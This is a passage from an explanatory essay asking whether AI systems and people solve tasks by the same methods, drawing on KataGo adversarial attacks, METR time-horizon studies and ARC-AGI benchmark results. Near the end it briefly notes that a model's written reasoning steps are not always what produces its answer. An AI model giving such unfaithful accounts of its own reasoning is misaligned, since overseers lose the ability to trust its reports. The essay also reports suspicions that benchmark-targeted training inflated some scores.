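A very different architecture had the same weakness, so the weakness probably doesn't come mainly from the inductive bias of convolutional networks, whose small local filters could have trouble with a ring that extends across the board. Tseng and colleagues think self-play is the likelier cause, because a program that plays only opponents like itself may never have to learn about positions that neither side would create. In the clock experiments, changing the network's attention was enough to change its algorithm, but here the training experience seems to have mattered more.

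Even after training on many examples of the attack, KataGo lost to variations that people barely notice. A person who understands why a ring of stones is vulnerable doesn't need to learn each variation separately, so KataGo probably represents these positions differently. No human champion has faced a comparable attack, since the attacking programs could train against a frozen copy of KataGo, whereas a person would probably notice the trick after a game or two and adapt. But that difference doesn't explain why KataGo still lost after it had trained on the attack.

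### How long the task takes a person

The strongest evidence against the fourth step comes from METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) assembled 170 tasks from software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning, which took people from about a second to 30 hours. One quick task was to pick out the shell script from four file names, and one eight-hour task was to make a program for testing financial trades run 30 times faster. The researchers timed skilled professionals on over 800 attempts and estimated the times for the few tasks that lacked a usable one.

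The average success rate of AI models fell steadily as the logarithm of the human time rose. The fit had an R² of about 0.83, where 1 would mean that human time predicts success perfectly. To describe a single model, Kwa and colleagues used the formula

chance of success = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is the time the task takes a person, and h is the model's *time horizon*, the length of task it completes half the time. The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a probability. The slope β measures how strongly success depends on t. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives 0.6 as a typical value, with logarithms to base 2. At that slope, a model with a one-hour horizon would complete 77 percent of 15-minute tasks, 35 percent of two-hour tasks and 14 percent of eight-hour tasks.

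For this kind of work, how hard a task is for people is a good guide to how hard it is for machines. *BRIDGE* (2026) proposes estimating how long new tasks would take people from how models perform on them. But the fit is only weak evidence that machines and people use the same algorithm, because the longest tasks take over 100,000 times as long as the shortest, and almost any method would do worse on the long ones over so wide a range.

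Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. The time a task took people predicted its difficulty for AI systems well overall, but two-minute tasks were almost as hard for the systems as thirty-minute ones. Raising a system's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

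METR has each system attempt each task several times. If the time a task takes people were all that determined a system's chance of success, about 60 percent of these sets of attempts would be all successes or all failures. Nguyen and Fithian found that 83 percent were. A system therefore tends to succeed or fail consistently on a given task, for reasons that the human time doesn't capture.

Different systems also tend to succeed on the same tasks, with an average correlation of about 0.73 in the data of Kwa and colleagues. This is partly because all of them do worse on long tasks. But tasks that take people equally long vary widely in difficulty for models, and different models tend to fail on the same ones. Models appear to share an order of difficulty that only partly matches the human one.

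People don't share a single order of difficulty either. When Kwa and colleagues tested models on real problems from METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. The models succeeded as often as one would expect from the contractors' times, but less often than one would expect from the maintainers' times, presumably because the maintainers already knew the software.

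### Where human time predicts little

The relationship is much weaker outside software. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) tested 41 language models on more than 6,000 kinds of task from across the US labour market, all involving text. Workers with experience of each task judged whether a manager would accept the result without changes.

When tasks took people ten times as long, the models' success rate fell by only about 6.6 percentage points, from 60 to 53 percent. With METR's typical slope, it would have fallen to about 17 percent. The researchers also analysed each broad group of occupations separately and found no statistically significant relationship between human time and success in about half of them.

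Some of this difference probably comes from the measurements. Mertens and colleagues relied on workers' estimates of how long a task takes, and errors in those estimates make the relationship look weaker than it is. Automatic tests of a program also catch mistakes that someone reading a report might miss. The researchers also used GPT-4 to select tasks on which a language model could save time, which excluded many of the tasks that are hardest for machines.

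But the tasks may also differ in structure. Later steps in a software project usually depend on earlier ones, so a single mistake can ruin the result. A long report may just contain more sections, each no harder than the last. METR offers a similar explanation for its results on video. Gemini 1.5 Pro's accuracy fell only from 82 percent on questions about videos under two minutes to 67 percent for videos of 30 to 60 minutes, perhaps because a question about a long video needs no more reasoning than one about a short video.

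Tasks that take people the same amount of time can also differ in difficulty for models, depending on the field. In 2025, time horizons for using a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and reasoning. A task that took a person a few minutes of clicking could therefore be as hard for a model as hours of programming. Epoch AI, a research organisation, gives an opposite example, in which AI systems quickly find information in texts that would take most people days to read. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes AI capabilities as "jagged" relative to human ones.

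These results support a weaker version of the fourth step. Human difficulty predicts machine success when longer tasks require longer chains of dependent steps, and when the tasks come from one field. It is much less useful for comparing tasks from different fields.

### How quickly the gaps close

Gaps between human and machine ability would be better evidence of a lasting difference if they persisted as machines improved. The ARC-AGI tests, which the computer scientist François Chollet began in 2019, are the best place to check whether they do. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, designs each version to be "easy for humans, hard for AI" (*ARC Prize 2025*, 2026). The designers look for tasks on which current systems fail, so each version is guaranteed to show a gap at first. That initial gap shows that such tasks exist, but not how common they are.

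The second version, ARC-AGI-2, consists of visual puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few examples. In May 2025, the best AI systems solved 3 percent of them, according to *ARC-AGI-2* (2025). In March 2026, *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* gave a figure below 20 percent and argued that machines rely on surface features. Four months later, Claude Opus 5 scored 90.4 percent.

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with simple turn-based games that come without instructions. Players have to work out the rules and the goal by trial and error. People with no prior knowledge solved all 135 environments. R&D World reports that the best AI system, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50 percent.

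That number is easy to misread, because the score measures efficiency as well as success. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, the formula for each level at launch was

score = (human actions ÷ AI actions)²

An AI system that took 100 actions to finish a level where a person needed 10 would therefore score 1 percent rather than 10. Later levels also count for more. At launch, the human figure came from the second-best of ten first-time players. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a slightly more lenient version that uses a player nearer the middle. Even allowing for the strict scoring, the systems did badly compared with people.

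Within about six months, the gap on ARC-AGI-3 closed under one way of running the test and narrowed by more than half under another. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 1.5 percent and GPT-5.6 Sol 7.8 percent. The commentator Alberto then wrote in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that if the trend continued, AI systems would master the test by the end of the year. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2 percent in July. On 3 September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent on the foundation's standard set-up, which allows fair comparisons between companies. It scored 99.9 percent with a set-up that uses OpenAI's own features for managing memory.

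The difference between those two scores shows why it is risky to infer how a model works from which tasks are hard for it. In the standard set-up, a model can carry forward only the notes it saves. The other set-up also preserves its earlier reasoning and condenses long histories. In July, OpenAI had been puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol could solve a longstanding open problem in mathematics but did badly at two-dimensional games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the higher score to retaining the model's reasoning and condensing its history.

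With those settings, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3 percent in OpenAI's own test, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. That is nearly five times the official 7.8 percent, not three times, so the two figures probably come from slightly different tests. Still, much of what looked like an inability to learn new games was an inability to remember earlier reasoning, and a person who forgot their reasoning after every move would also play badly.

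### What a closed gap proves

If a system closes the gap with people on a test, it has acquired the tested ability, at least for similar tasks. This refutes any claim that its design made the ability impossible, but the system may still do the task differently from people.

Astra doesn't seem to play much like a typical person. It used fewer actions than the median person on 96 percent of levels, and in one run it needed about half as many on average. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) reports that ARC Prize revised five of its metrics after publication, so the exact figures may be less reliable than the overall result. ARC Prize observed that Astra described the games as logical rules and invented a shorthand to keep track of them and plan its moves. Opus 5 had translated some tasks into algebra and written equations for reflections.

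Most people probably don't play simple games by writing equations, so the shorthand is a reason to suspect a different algorithm. It isn't proof, because a mathematician might write equations too, and a model's written steps aren't always the ones that produce its answer, as Claude's account of its own addition showed.

The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* points out that Anthropic could have trained Opus 5 on games similar to those in ARC-AGI-3, because it developed the model after the benchmark's format became public. Guanghan Ning tested this possibility with Witness, a private set of interactive puzzles. Opus 5 improved on Opus 4.8 by much less on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. In a game with common mechanics, it stated the hidden rules before its first move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this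 pattern fits training on particular types of game, although his test can't show how Anthropic trained the model.

### Equal scores, different methods

Once two systems get everything right, their scores can't distinguish between them, and error consistency has no errors to compare.

How hard people find a question stops predicting whether a model will get it right once the model gets most questions right. METR found that the time people need for a question in GPQA Diamond, a hard science exam, was related to the success of the older GPT-4 Turbo but hardly at all to that of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which answered most of the questions correctly. A weak relationship between human difficulty and machine success may therefore mean only that the test has become too easy for the machine. Nearly every test that people can write and mark would be too easy for a superintelligence.

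One solution is to change the conditions until errors return. o1 was about as good at sorting words into reverse alphabetical order as into the usual order, which is far more common in its training text. When McCoy and colleagues made the lists harder by using only words that begin with *i*, o1 did substantially better with the usual order. The attacks on KataGo similarly revealed a problem with rings that ordinary games would never have exposed. If people and a machine fail on the same items under the new conditions, that is better evidence of a shared method than two perfect scores.

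Researchers can also compare the order in which machines and people acquire abilities. AlphaZero learned about material before king safety, as beginners do, but its openings developed differently from those of human players. Successive language models provide a rougher test. In Nguyen and Fithian's analysis, the models' success on tasks that take people 4 minutes and on tasks that take them 15 minutes rose almost together. The order of learning depends partly on the training data, so this evidence is strongest when both learners have had similar experience.

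The number of tokens a model uses on each item can reveal a difference in difficulty even when the model makes no errors. o1 formed acronyms from the first letters of words with 100 percent accuracy and from the second letters with 99.9 percent, but it used far more tokens for the second letters, a task that is rarer in its training text. OpenAI kept o1's reasoning hidden, but users could still see how many tokens it had used, which made the comparison possible.

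To learn whether a machine's costs are human-like, researchers would have to compare them with how long people take on the same items, while holding the machine's settings constant. On the standard version of ARC-AGI-3, Astra's whole run cost about 48,000 dollars at medium reasoning effort but only about 26,000 at maximum effort, because it needed fewer moves.
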